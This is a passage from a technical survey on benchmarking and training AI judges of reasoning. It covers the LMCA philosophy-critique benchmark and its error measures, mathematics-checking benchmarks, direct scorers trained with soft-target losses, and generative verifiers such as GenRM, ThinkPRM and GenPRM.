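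A fair test of a judge compares its ranking error with the error expected from guessing on the same data. A random judge reverses each pair half the time, so its expected error is half the average difference between the experts' scores. In the example, the differences are 0.65, 0.95 and 0.30, which gives a random judge an expected error of 0.32. The judge in the example makes 68% of that error, so it does better than chance, even though its error is higher than the 0.173 that random ratings get on the real data. Random ratings have a lower error there because the experts' scores for the real critiques are much closer together, with an average difference of about 0.35. GPT-5, the best model in the 2025 test, had an error of 0.080, or 46% of the random figure on the real data.

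In that test, which covered 856 pairs across 255 positions, OpenAI's o3-pro scored 0.083 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.090, a difference well within the margins of error. GPT-4.1 nano, a very small model, scored 0.173, the same as random ratings. Turning on a model's "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, made little difference: Opus 4.1 went from 0.090 to 0.086, and Claude Sonnet 4 went from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues suspect that developers train this mode mostly on mathematics and code, and that the skill doesn't carry over to conceptual questions.

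The ranking error discards a lot of data. In the 2025 release, 163 of the 442 positions had only one critique and so offered no pairs. This makes it harder to train on part of LMCA and test on the rest. The margin of error on GPT-5's score was ±0.016 with all 255 positions, but ±0.07, about as large as the score itself, with the 19 positions in the agreement trial. Holding back a fifth of the 255 positions for testing would give a margin of nearly ±0.04, too wide to confirm most improvements from training. Comparing two judges on the same pairs narrows the margin somewhat, because both are scored on the same hard cases.

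A second measure in the paper uses all the critiques and most of the rubric. It is a weighted sum of the absolute differences between the judge's ratings and the expert's:

- 0.5 for the overall score
- 0.2 for centrality times strength
- 0.1 each for clarity and correctness
- 0.05 each for dead weight and single issue

If the expert rates a critique's clarity below 0.5, only the overall and clarity scores count, each weighted by half, because the other ratings of an unclear text mean little. Cooper gave the mistaken critique about Aunt Dahlia 0 for strength, correctness and overall quality, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9, 1.0 and 0.9. Their other ratings matched, so the loss is 0.5 × 0.9 (overall) + 0.2 × 0.9 (strength) + 0.1 × 1.0 (correctness) = 0.73, about three times the model's average of 0.242.

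Unlike the ranking error, this measure penalizes a judge for scoring every critique too high. It suits uses where the score itself matters, such as deciding whether a model has written a very strong critique. But it also rewards a judge for giving mostly low scores, which takes little skill because most critiques in the dataset are weak.

### How high a perfect judge could score

By the August 2026 release, the headline measure for LMCA was a correlation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, defines the score as the Pearson correlation between the model's overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings, multiplied by 100. The correlation for the three critiques in the example above is 0.66, which would be a score of 66.

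This change makes it easier for a judge to exploit the differences between human-written and model-written critiques noted earlier. The ranking error compares only critiques of the same position, but the correlation also compares critiques of different positions, so a judge can raise its correlation by learning which kinds of text tend to score well. The correlation can, however, use positions with only one critique.

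Because the experts' ratings are noisy, even a perfect judge would score only about 85. Cooper and colleagues estimate this from how well the experts agree, including on the roughly 50 arguments that four to six people rated independently.

The ceiling follows from the agreement between raters under the standard theory of measurement error, which models each rating as the critique's true quality plus random noise. If ρ is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from true quality, two equally careful raters will correlate at ρ, since both add noise. A perfect judge adds none, so it correlates with a single rater at √ρ, which is higher and is the ceiling. A ceiling of 0.85 therefore corresponds to a ρ of 0.85², or about 0.72.

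On this simple model, a judge that scores about 72 agrees with the labels as well as a second expert would. A score between 72 and 85 would mean that the judge is more consistent than a single human rater. But the model's assumptions are rough, because some LMCA labels are averages of several ratings and raters' errors aren't purely random. Each person has stable intuitions about what makes an argument persuasive, so a judge trained mostly on Cooper's ratings could learn her intuitions and pass 85 without getting better at judging arguments.

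Developers can also raise the best score a judge can reach by improving the labels. In the 2025 agreement trial, Cooper and colleagues treated the average rating after discussion as the truth and used the weighted sum of differences from it as the loss for each set of ratings. A judge that gave those final averages would have had a loss of 0.126 against Cooper's first ratings, but only 0.079 against her ratings after she rechecked them. Rechecking removed more than a third of the unavoidable loss before she discussed the ratings with other raters.

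By the same measure, the best models in 2025 were approaching the level of agreement between experts but had not reached it. On the 209 critiques that both Oesterheld and Cooper had rated, Oesterheld's loss against Cooper's first ratings was 0.139, compared with 0.208 for GPT-5. Two other raters also came closer to Cooper's ratings than GPT-5 did.

### Standings in 2026

LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. The other 40% is split equally between two benchmarks that don't involve judging arguments. ACCoRD tests whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences are logically consistent. For example, a model shouldn't rate "A and B" as more likely than A alone. Models generated nearly 14,000 such constraints, and the index uses 567 that the researchers checked by hand. DTBench has 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, about situations such as dealing with a near-copy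 of oneself or with someone who can accurately predict one's choices.

On 10 August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index, 73.6 ± 2.1. Cooper and colleagues estimate the index's ceiling at about 91, based on limits of 85 on LMCA and 100 on the other two benchmarks. Because those two can contribute at most 40 points to the index, Opus 5 must have scored at least 56 on LMCA. The top LMCA scores were still well below the limit of 85. Index scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and the researchers loosely expected LMCA to begin to saturate around August 2027.

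General ability doesn't fully determine a model's score on the index. Claude Fable 5 led Anthropic's models on many other benchmarks but not on this one, even though Opus 5 answered the questions Fable 5 refused. Fable 5 got 98% of the DTBench questions right, so that part of the index is nearly saturated. ACCoRD, which measures consistency, leaves more room for improvement, but a high score there would be weaker evidence of good judgment because a model can be perfectly consistent and still wrong.

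### Benchmarks for mathematics, code and science

ProcessBench and PRMBench both test whether a judge can find errors in reasoning steps. ProcessBench has 3,400 expert-labelled solutions, mostly to competition and olympiad problems. When it came out in December 2024, OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini already scored 87.9, compared with 61.9 for GPT-4o. ProcessBench is probably too easy to separate frontier models now, but it remains useful for testing small models that score steps, such as the four that Zhang and colleagues trained on different labels.

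PRMBench covers a wider range of faults, including redundant steps, circular reasoning and missing conditions as well as plain mistakes. It has 6,216 problems with 83,456 step labels. In the original tests, in January 2025, the best model scored 68.8, where guessing gives about 50. That left plenty of room for improvement then, but the result is too old to show how current models would do. A model added most of the faults to correct solutions, so PRMBench shares some of the weaknesses of planted errors.

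JudgeBench, RewardBench 2 and PPE Correctness all test whether a judge prefers better answers. The main JudgeBench set has 350 pairs of answers to hard questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. In each pair, one answer is right and the other wrong. GPT-4o wrote both, which makes it harder for the judge to choose by style. The judge is given each pair in both orders. In late 2024, GPT-4o scored about 57% and o1-preview about 75%, so reasoning models had already made large gains.

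In RewardBench 2, the judge picks one good answer from four, so guessing gives 25% in most categories. The best judges had passed 95% on the benchmark it replaced, and scores fell by about 20 points on average. Only part of it tests reasoning, since it also covers safety, following instructions and staying on topic. PPE Correctness takes questions from established benchmarks, including MATH and the science test GPQA, and samples many answers to each, so developers can use it to measure both pairwise accuracy and the gain in best-of-N.

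*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five datasets that can reveal when a judge rejects a solution for the wrong reason. They cover medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban, an artificial language with a strict grammar. Experts either confirmed that each long solution was correct or identified its specific errors, so a tester can check whether the judge found the real flaw. On some of the tasks, experts did better than the best models of early 2025. Testers can also use the datasets to check whether a judge trained on mathematical steps can find errors in other fields.

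Recchia and colleagues focused on errors serious enough to produce a wrong final conclusion. This makes the labels clearer, but it means that a judge can often detect a flawed solution by working out the answer itself, without finding the error. Testers can guard against this by checking which error the judge names instead of recording only "right" or "wrong".

In November 2025, Google DeepMind released IMO-GradingBench, which tests judges of proofs against 1,000 human grades for solutions to olympiad-style problems. Grading a proof is harder than checking a final answer because the judge has to decide how much credit an incomplete argument deserves. DeepMind also built an automatic grader whose average scores for different models had a correlation above 0.9 with human scores. This is good evidence for using the grader to rank models, but weaker evidence for trusting its grade on any single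 proof, because errors on individual proofs can cancel out in an average.

### Whether a better score means a more useful judge

The experiment by Zhang and colleagues on sources of step labels directly compares benchmark scores with usefulness in selecting answers. Their four step scorers differed by almost 28 points on ProcessBench but by less than two points in best-of-eight accuracy, and the correlation between the two results was only about 0.3. Four scorers are too few to establish a general rule, but the experiment shows that a scorer can gain more than 15 points in finding errors without getting better at selecting answers.

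RewardBench 2 compared many more judges and found a closer link. Scores on the benchmark correlated strongly with results in best-of-N selection. This is not very surprising, since picking the best of four answers is itself a small best-of-N task. The link was weaker when the judges supplied rewards for reinforcement learning, where a judge built from a different base model than the policy could do badly despite a high benchmark score.

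The test should resemble the planned use as closely as possible. A judge meant for best-of-N should be tested on choosing among answers from the model it will be used with, including several plausible wrong answers to each question. A judge meant to find errors should be tested on flawed solutions with correct final answers, because checking the answer alone won't reveal those errors. For philosophical arguments, the closest equivalent is ranking several critiques of the same position, so the ranking error is still worth reporting alongside the correlation.

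## Training a judge to give a score directly

To train a direct scorer, developers need a label for each trace, but no written explanation. The label can be a right-or-wrong mark or a graded rating, such as an expert's rating of a philosophical argument.

### Classifying solutions as right or wrong

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI set out the standard method in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), which also introduced GSM8K. They fine-tuned one model, the generator, on about 7,500 problems with worked solutions. They then sampled 100 solutions to each problem from it, marked each solution correct if it reached the right final answer, and trained a second model, the judge, on the resulting roughly 750,000 examples. They trained the generator for only two passes through the problems, because with longer training its solutions became too similar to one another.

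The judge needs an output that isn't a word. Developers usually reserve one token in the vocabulary for this, take the number *z* that the model computes for it after reading the solution, and convert *z* into a score *r* between 0 and 1. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang and colleagues describe the usual form, which trains the following score with the cross-entropy loss introduced earlier:

*r* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*))

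The slope of that loss with respect to *z* is *r* − *y*, where *y* is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one. If the judge gives a solution 0.95, the size of the correction is 0.95 when the solution is wrong and 0.05 when it is right. Squared error, (*r* − *y*)², has a slope of 2(*r* − *y*)*r*(1 − *r*), which is only 0.09 for the same confident mistake. Cross-entropy should therefore correct confident mistakes much faster, but Cobbe and colleagues used squared error and found that switching to cross-entropy made a negligible difference.

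When the judge chose among 100 solutions from a generator with 6 billion parameters, the results were slightly better than those of a 175-billion-parameter generator without a judge. The judge didn't help when the training set was small, probably because it learned to recognise the right answers to the training problems before it learned anything general about sound reasoning.

Cobbe and colleagues found two ways to reduce this memorising. One was to train the judge to give a score after every token of the solution instead of only at the end. This was harder to learn and slower at first, but eventually gave better results. The other was dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network during training. With dropout, the judge that scored only at the end reached about the same level. Continuing to train the judge to predict the text of solutions also helped.

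It is less clear how carefully such a judge checks the working. A large generator with a small judge did much better than a small generator with a large judge, which led Cobbe and colleagues to suspect that the judge often relied on fairly coarse cues. A direct scorer also cannot write out calculations before giving its score. When Cobbe and colleagues trained the 6-billion-parameter model to give final answers without any working, it solved 5.2% of problems instead of 20.6%. Judging is easier than solving because the steps are already written out, but the comparison shows how much accuracy a model can lose when it has to answer immediately.

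Developers still use this recipe. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) trains a small judge with the same loss on 16 answers to each of about 7,300 questions from MATH, and uses its scores for weighted voting. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version without the reserved token, in which the model learns to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether the solution is correct. If the model assigns all its probability to those two words, the probability of "Yes" is 1 / (1 + exp(−(*z*_Yes − *z*_No))), so the mathematics is the same as before. Because the score now comes from ordinary words, it is easy to move from two possible answers to ten.

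### Reading a graded score from one pass

A right-or-wrong label doesn't suit a critique that refutes half of a position. For graded ratings, developers can ask for a digit from 0 to 9 and average the digits by probability, as described earlier. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) applies softmax only to the numbers *z*ₖ for the allowed ratings, which here makes the probabilities *p*(*k*) of the ten digits add up to 1. The score is then the expected value, or mean:

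score = Σₖ *k* · *p*(*k*)

Single-digit scores are convenient because each is normally one token, so the model's next-token probabilities give the whole distribution over scores. A score of 10 or 0.85 might take several tokens. The model runs once and generates no text, so random sampling can't make the score vary between runs.

Another option is to use the most likely digit as the score instead of the mean. *JudgeMoE* (2026) calls the most likely digit the hard score and the mean the soft score. Suppose a judge assigns one critique probabilities of 0.15 for a 6, 0.45 for a 7 and 0.40 for an 8, and assigns another 0.40 for a 6, 0.45 for a 7 and 0.15 for an 8. Both critiques have a hard score of 7, but their soft scores are 7.25 and 6.75. *TrustJudge* (2025) attributes many of the inconsistencies between judges' scores and their comparisons to the information that the hard score loses.

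The mean also has statistical advantages. The most likely digit is the best choice if only exact matches count, but the mean gives the lowest expected squared error. *REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the mean of the true score, given what the judge has read, also gives the highest possible Pearson correlation, which is now the headline measure on LMCA. These results apply fully only if the judge's probabilities are accurate, which we can't assume of a real model.

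Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the mean with the most likely value, using models that they hadn't trained for the task. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons, across four judges and several ways of asking for a judgment. The table shows how often two of the judges picked the better of two answers on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, when they scored each answer separately on a scale of 1 to 9.

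| Judge | Explanation before the score | Most likely score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 85.1% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4o | No | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 69.6% | 72.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 72.2% | 79.3% |

The gains without an explanation were larger on the reasoning questions, at 7.7 points for GPT-4o and 17.1 for Llama. Ties account for most of the difference. Without an explanation, the most likely score was the same for both answers in 17% of GPT-4o's pairs and 35% of Llama's. On those pairs, the mean was still higher for the better answer about 70% of the time. Asking for scores from 1 to 99 still left the most likely score tied in 20% of GPT-4o's pairs and 24% of Llama's, and it didn't make the mean more accurate.

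Wang and colleagues found that writing a short explanation first often made the scores worse, especially for the smaller models, and narrowed the distribution. For GPT-4o on RewardBench, the average standard deviation fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. They suggest that the model settles on one line of reasoning as it writes, so the final digit no longer reflects its initial uncertainty. But they tried only one explanation prompt in each setting, and their models are now old and were not trained to check reasoning. The result is therefore much weaker as evidence against judges that write out their checks than as evidence for using the mean, which it supports well.

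Taking the mean doesn't help much if the model's probabilities contain little useful information. In *TRACT*, Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025) took mean scores from an untrained 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and these had an average correlation of only 0.247 with the reference scores on four test sets. *JudgeMoE* reports that the best range of scores varies between judges and between tasks, so zero to nine is a convenient default but not necessarily the best choice.

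### Turning a rating into a training target

To train a judge on graded ratings, developers have to convert each rating into a target that a loss function can compare with the ten probabilities. The simplest way is to round the rating to the nearest digit and apply ordinary cross-entropy, which ignores the order of the digits. Chiang and colleagues point out that if the right score is 1, the loss is the same whether the judge puts its remaining probability on 2 or on 5.

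Squared error on the mean score does take the order of the scores into account, but it doesn't constrain the shape of the distribution. On a scale from 0 to 1, a judge that puts half its probability on 0 and half on 1 has a mean of 0.5, and so does a judge that puts all its probability on 0.5. If the expert's rating is 0.5, both have a loss of zero, even though the first judge puts all its probability on the critique being either worthless or perfect.

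The slopes of the two losses show why squared error doesn't correct this. For squared error, the slope with respect to *z*ₖ is 2(*m* − *y*) · *p*(*k*) · (*k* − *m*), where *m* is the judge's mean score and *y* is now the expert's rating in digits. Once *m* equals *y*, every slope is zero and that example stops affecting training. For cross-entropy against a target distribution *q*, the slope is *p*(*k*) − *q*(*k*), which is zero for every digit only when the whole distribution matches the target.

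*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* therefore uses a Gaussian soft cross-entropy. Its target is a bell curve centred on the expert's rating, with most of the probability on the nearest digits:

*q*(*k*) ∝ exp(−(*k* − *μ*)² / 2*σ*²)

loss = −Σₖ *q*(*k*) log *p*(*k*)

Here *μ* is the expert's rating converted to the digit scale, *σ* is the width of the curve, and the values of *q* are scaled to add up to 1. Take an expert rating of 0.7. If 0 to 1 maps onto 0 to 9, then *μ* is 6.3. With an illustrative width of one digit, the target is:

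| Digit | 0–3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target probability | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

A judge that matches this target exactly has a loss of 1.42, the lowest possible. A judge that puts probability 0.29 on 0, 0.69 on 9 and 0.0025 on each digit in between also has a mean of 6.3, so its squared error is zero, but its Gaussian soft cross-entropy is 5.93. The loss also penalizes near misses lightly, which makes sense when the expert could as easily have given 0.65 or 0.75.

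However, squared error on the mean can work well. Chiang and colleagues fine-tuned the Mistral model on about 100,000 evaluations written by GPT-4, with scores from 1 to 5. Without written reasoning, training on squared error gave an average correlation of 0.623 across the four test sets, compared with 0.488 for ordinary cross-entropy. Some of that gain may come from how the scores were read, since the squared-error judge used the mean score and the cross-entropy judge used the most likely one. The risk of failure may also be greater with a few hundred examples than with 100,000. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* doesn't report training the same judge with squared error, so its reason for choosing the Gaussian is plausible but untested.

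It is also possible to combine the two kinds of loss. In *REAL*, Zhang and colleagues add a term to the squared error that rewards the judge for putting probability on the correct digit:

loss = (*m* − *y*)² − *λ* log *p*(*y*)

The weight *λ* sets how much the second term counts. That term discourages a judge from splitting its probability between the two ends of the scale, but it can be used only when the rating is exactly one of the digits.

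Another option is to divide the target between the two nearest digits, so a rating of 3.7 becomes 0.3 on 3 and 0.7 on 4. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) uses this kind of target to test judges' probabilities. The best evidence for a wider spread comes from *Stop Regressing* (2024), in which models that learned to predict future rewards in Atari games did better with Gaussian targets than with two-point ones. This may be because the wider spread reduces overfitting and teaches the model to treat neighbouring values as similar. Both effects would be useful for a judge with little training data, though predicting game scores is very different from rating arguments.

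If several people have rated each item, developers can use the spread of their ratings instead of a Gaussian. *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge* trains a judge to match that spread. Most LMCA entries have only one rating, so the Gaussian has to represent the disagreement that other raters might have shown. *Modeling Subjectivity in Cognitive Appraisal with Language Models* (2025) uses almost the same target for the same reason, after checking that most of its ratings cluster around a single peak.

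A Gaussian with one fixed width only roughly matches how experts rate critiques. Cooper and colleagues found that when raters' scores for a critique's strength fell between 0.2 and 0.8 and differed by less than 0.3, the raters sometimes could find no concrete reason for the difference. Near the ends of the scale, even the gap between 0.01 and 0.1 usually had a clear explanation. A curve wide enough for the middle is therefore probably too wide at the ends. The scale also cuts off half of a curve centered at either end, so with a width of one digit, the targets for ratings of 0 and 1 have means of about 0.06 and 0.94. This doesn't change the order of the targets, so it matters little for ranking critiques, but it would matter to anyone who used the scores as absolute grades.

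### A direct scorer for philosophical argument

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* applies this method to LMCA. The dataset has many expert ratings but few comments explaining them, and writing example reasoning for each critique would take experts far longer than rating it. A direct scorer can learn from the ratings alone. It also takes little compute to run, whereas the usual way of testing models on LMCA is to have them reason at length several times about each critique and average the ratings.

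The team used Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. The prompt contains the argument, the critique and the rubric's guidance on the overall score. The original version had the model think step by step and return a number between 0 and 1. The team changed it to request a single digit.

Before training anything, they checked how much accuracy a model loses when it scores a critique immediately. The table shows the ranking error (lower is better).

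| Model | Score given at once | With written reasoning, three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 0.1082 | 0.0997 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0651 | 0.0501 |

Written reasoning cut Qwen's error by about 8% and Opus 4.8's by about 23%. The Opus figures are harder to interpret because Anthropic doesn't provide the model's token probabilities. The team instead approximated its direct score by turning off extended thinking, asking for a rating from 0 to 99 and averaging eight samples. This was a small test, but it suggests that Qwen loses little accuracy by scoring directly, and that a stronger model may lose more.

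The team then trained a rank-16 LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. For a layer with a 5,000 by 5,000 grid of weights, or 25 million in total, a rank-16 adapter learns a 5,000 by 16 grid and a 16 by 5,000 grid, then multiplies them to get a correction for the full grid. The two smaller grids contain only 160,000 adjustable numbers, or 0.64% of the original number. Training therefore uses far fewer computing resources, and the correction can change the layer in only a limited number of ways.

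They divided the data into training and test sets in five ways and trained a separate judge on each split, going through the training set three times. The trained judge had a lower ranking error than the original Qwen on all five test sets. It closed about half the gap between the original Qwen and Opus 4.8, and often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both Claude models had the advantage of reasoning in full and rating each critique three times, while the trained judge produced its score in one pass.

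Three passes through the data were too few. On one of the five splits, the team trained a new judge for twelve passes. They also held back a quarter of the training positions for validation, which left 262 critiques for training instead of 343.

| Judge, tested on the fourth split | Ranking error |
|---|---|
| Original Qwen 3.6-27B | 0.1106 |
| After three passes | 0.0758 |
| After twelve passes | 0.0532 |

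The longer training cut the original error by 52%, compared with 31% after three passes. The fit between the judge's scores and the expert ratings on the training set also rose, from 0.20 to 0.98. Memorisation alone wouldn't have lowered the judge's error on critiques it hadn't seen, although such a close fit to so few examples would normally suggest memorisation. The final error is close to the 0.0501 that Opus 4.8 achieved with written reasoning, but that result came from the separate preliminary test, so the two aren't directly comparable.

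The result for twelve passes comes from a single split, and small LMCA test sets give noisy results. The fall from 0.1106 to 0.0532 is large, and the team tested all three judges on the same critiques, but the further gain from three passes to twelve is less certain until someone repeats it on the other splits.

The team concludes that current models can judge arguments better than their answers to an ordinary prompt suggest, which seems at least partly right. A few hundred ratings are too few to teach a model much philosophy, so training probably helped it use knowledge it already had. The improvement can't come simply from learning that most critiques in LMCA get low scores, because lowering every score by the same amount leaves the ranking error unchanged. Much of the gain came from weak critiques that the original model had overrated, and the gain persisted when the team reworded the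 critiques.

But the judge may also have learned one person's standards, because Emery Cooper gave most of both the training and test ratings. Testing the judge against experts whose ratings weren't used in training would help show how much of the gain comes from judging arguments better.

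## Training a judge to write out its checks first

A direct scorer can miss an error that one line of arithmetic would expose. A generative judge writes out such checks before giving its verdict. Developers train it to imitate examples that each contain a written check and a verdict. Few such checks exist, so much of the work is producing good ones.

### From a written check to a score

The method comes from *Generative Verifiers*, in which Zhang and colleagues call their judge GenRM. In its simplest form, GenRM is the direct scorer described earlier that answers "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a solution is correct. The version that writes first, GenRM-CoT (for "chain of thought"), receives the instruction "Let's verify step by step", generates a check and then answers the same question. Its score is

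*r* = *p*("Yes" | problem, solution, check)

The model samples the check at random, so a second run can produce a different check and a different score. A check can also contain mistakes of its own. To reduce their effect, Zhang and colleagues sample *K* checks and average the results:

*r* = (1/*K*) Σᵢ *p*("Yes" | problem, solution, checkᵢ)

They normally set *K* to 32. If 24 of the checks end with a probability of 0.02 for "Yes" and the other eight end with 0.98, the score is 0.26.

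Training uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss on every token of the check and the verdict. The verdict is a single word at the end, so nearly all the tokens that the judge learns to predict belong to the check. Zhang and colleagues also train the same model to solve problems, by adding the loss on correct solutions:

loss = *L*(checks and verdicts) + *λ* · *L*(correct solutions)

On GSM8K they set the weight *λ* to 1/4. Learning to solve problems made the judge more accurate on every task they tried, although too large a weight made it worse. Learning to check also helped the model solve problems, in that at least one of its *N* solutions was right more often.

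### Producing checks to learn from

The obvious way to get training examples is to ask a model to check solutions with known answers and keep the checks that reach the right verdict. This also keeps lucky guesses, because there are only two possible verdicts and a guess is right half the time. Suppose a model finds the error in 40% of wrong solutions and guesses on the rest. Then 70% of its checks on wrong solutions reach the right verdict, and three in seven of those are lucky guesses with reasoning that doesn't support the verdict. A judge trained on these checks would learn to write that kind of reasoning too.

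Zhang and colleagues instead gave the model a reference solution, labelled "Expected Answer", and told it to use this to find any wrong step. Comparing a solution with a reference is easier than finding an error without one. Any model-written solution that reached the right final answer could serve as the reference, so they didn't need human explanations or a stronger model. Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote both the solutions and the checks.

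They still removed checks with the wrong verdict. They also dropped all of a solution's checks unless more than half agreed with the answer key, because the key can approve a solution that reached the right answer by bad reasoning. Finally, they took the reference out of the training examples, since the judge won't have one when it is used. Judges trained on these checks did much better than judges trained on checks written without a reference. Several different checks of each solution also worked better than one, perhaps because their errors differed.

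The trained judge still writes the heading "Expected Answer", but now fills in its own working. One test problem shows how this helps. Tim cancels a $60 cable package. He pays $10 for Netflix and also takes Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost $10 each, with 20% off for buying the two together. How much does he save? The solution takes 20% off $10 instead of $20, which gives $8 for the pair and a saving of $42. A classifier gave this solution a score of 0.999.

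GenRM-CoT gave the wrong solution a score of 0.0015. In its check, it calculated that the two services cost $20, or $16 after the discount, which brings Tim's total to $26 and his saving to $34. The wrong solution is easy to accept because its arithmetic is correct for the numbers it uses. The judge caught the error by solving that part of the problem again, which suggests that how well it can check solutions depends heavily on how well it can solve problems.

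A judge can reach the right verdict even when its check is faulty. In another problem, John was twice as old as Jim 20 years ago and is 28 now, so Jim is 24. The solution sets up a wrong equation and gets 44. GenRM-CoT marks the equation as correct and only the last step as wrong, then correctly derives 24. Its verdict of "No" is right, but a student who relied on the check would look for the mistake in the wrong place.

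### Results in mathematics

On GSM8K, Gemini 1.0 Pro solved 73% of the problems with one attempt each. Accuracy rose to 93.4% when a GenRM-CoT judge built on Gemma 2 9B, a much smaller model, chose among 16 of Gemini's solutions to each problem. The same judge, trained only on grade-school problems, raised accuracy on MATH from 28% to 44.6% by choosing among 32 solutions. On both tests it beat majority voting, a classifier, a judge trained on ranked pairs, and Gemini 1.0 Pro prompted to write checks but not trained as a judge.

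Most of these gains come from using any trained judge. The table shows best-of-N accuracy on mathematics questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, again with judges trained only on grade-school problems.

| Questions | Single answer | Classifier | GenRM-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
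| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

The generative judge's lead over the classifier grows from 0.5 points on the easiest questions to 3.5 on the hardest. The version of GenRM that answers "Yes" or "No" immediately does about as well as the classifier or slightly better, so most of the lead comes from the written checks.

Better checks would probably increase it. Zhang and colleagues also trained a 2-billion-parameter judge on two simple tasks, sorting words and joining their last letters, for which a program could write flawless checks. Using this judge to choose answers raised average accuracy from 5% to 45.3%, almost as high as a perfect selector would have reached.

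### Checking every step

GenRM-CoT usually comments on each step, but its training filter tests only the final verdict. In 2025, two projects trained judges to write a check and a verdict for every step, and used those step verdicts to filter the training examples.

*Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) started with models that already wrote long reasoning before answering. These models were poor judges without further training. Changing a few words of the instructions could move their scores by 3 to 4 points. They sometimes solved the problem from scratch instead of checking the solution, or repeated themselves until they ran out of space.

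Khalifa and colleagues had QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, check solutions from PRM800K, then trained their judge, ThinkPRM, on the checks. They kept a check only if it was reasonably short and its verdict on every step matched the human label. They stopped once they had kept 1,000 checks, which used about 8,000 step labels. Training their largest judge on these took 4.5 hours on one graphics processor.

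The 14-billion-parameter ThinkPRM was better at finding errors in ProcessBench than a classifier built on the same model and trained on all of PRM800K, which has about 712,000 step labels. It was also better at choosing answers outside mathematics, by 8% on physics questions and 4.5% on programming problems. The physics test had only 86 questions, so the 8% lead there amounts to at most about seven questions.

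Comparing 8,000 labels with 712,000 somewhat overstates the saving, because ThinkPRM also learned from the text of the checks, which a strong reasoning model had written, while the classifier had only the labels. Still, a team with a good reasoning model and little money for labelling can clearly do well with this method. ThinkPRM improved when Khalifa and colleagues increased its training data to 65,000 checks.

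They also tested how much the filter matters. They trained one small judge on 65,000 checks with correct verdicts on every step, and another on 128,000 checks whose last verdict matched whether the final answer was correct. The first judge guided a model's search for solutions much better, despite having about half as much training data. This is good evidence that filtering on the final verdict alone lets in many bad checks.

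Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, added a second kind of check. For each step, their judge writes an analysis and then a short program that tests the step. The system runs the program and adds its output to the text before the judge gives its verdict. The score for step *t* is

*r*ₜ = *p*("Yes" | problem, steps 1 to *t*, checks 1 to *t*, program outputs 1 to *t*)

Zhao and colleagues labelled steps without human annotators. They sampled completions to estimate the chance of reaching the right answer before and after each step, and marked the step correct if the chance after it was at least 80% of the chance before. A step that cuts the chance from 60% to 30% is therefore marked wrong, although it would count as correct under the usual hard label because some completions still succeed. This rule raised the judge's ProcessBench score from 73.2 to 75.2, but it can also penalise a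 valid step that leads in an unhelpful direction.

QwQ-32B then wrote the checks and gave its own verdicts on the steps. Zhao and colleagues discarded every solution where these verdicts differed from the completion labels, about 51% of the data, and trained on the remaining 23,000 examples. The table shows ProcessBench scores for 7-billion-parameter judges trained on different parts of these data. The judges that write checks average eight samples.

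| What the judge writes before its verdict | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.0 |
| Programs only, with their output | 69.6 |
| Analysis only | 78.8 |
| Analysis and programs, with their output | 80.5 |

The comparison between these judges is some of the clearest evidence that writing out checks helps, because they share the same training solutions and labels. Most of the benefit comes from the written analysis, and the programs add less than two points. Even with a single sample, the full judge scored 75.2, compared with 60.0 for the judge that wrote nothing. On the easier problems in the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, the full judge scored 78.7 with one sample, below the 82.4 of the Qwen team's direct step scorer, which is the same size but had far more training data.

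A written check can also help the model that produced the solution. Zhao and colleagues gave two models the judge's comments on their faulty steps and asked them to revise their answers. After three rounds, average accuracy on four mathematics tests rose from 45.7% to 51.5%. When the models criticised their own work instead, accuracy reached only 46.1%.

Step-by-step generative judges have their own weaknesses. Khalifa and colleagues found that once ThinkPRM marked a step wrong, it was more likely to mark later steps wrong. Its scores also clustered near 0 and 1, which makes it hard to rank several good solutions. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists several successors, including one for problems with images and others that learn partly from their own judgments. Developers have since trained generative judges by reinforcement learning, which rewards a judge when the checks it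 writes lead to a correct verdict.

### When writing helps

Many recent models have a "thinking" mode that can be turned on or off, so researchers can test the value of written reasoning without training a new judge. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues did this in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), testing three small Qwen 3 models on RewardBench and presenting every pair of answers in both orders. The table shows the accuracy of the largest model (4 billion parameters) and how much more computation it used with thinking on.

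| Category | Thinking off | Thinking on | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1% | 96.1% | 1.5× |
| Hard chat | 60.1% | 78.8% | 1.9× |
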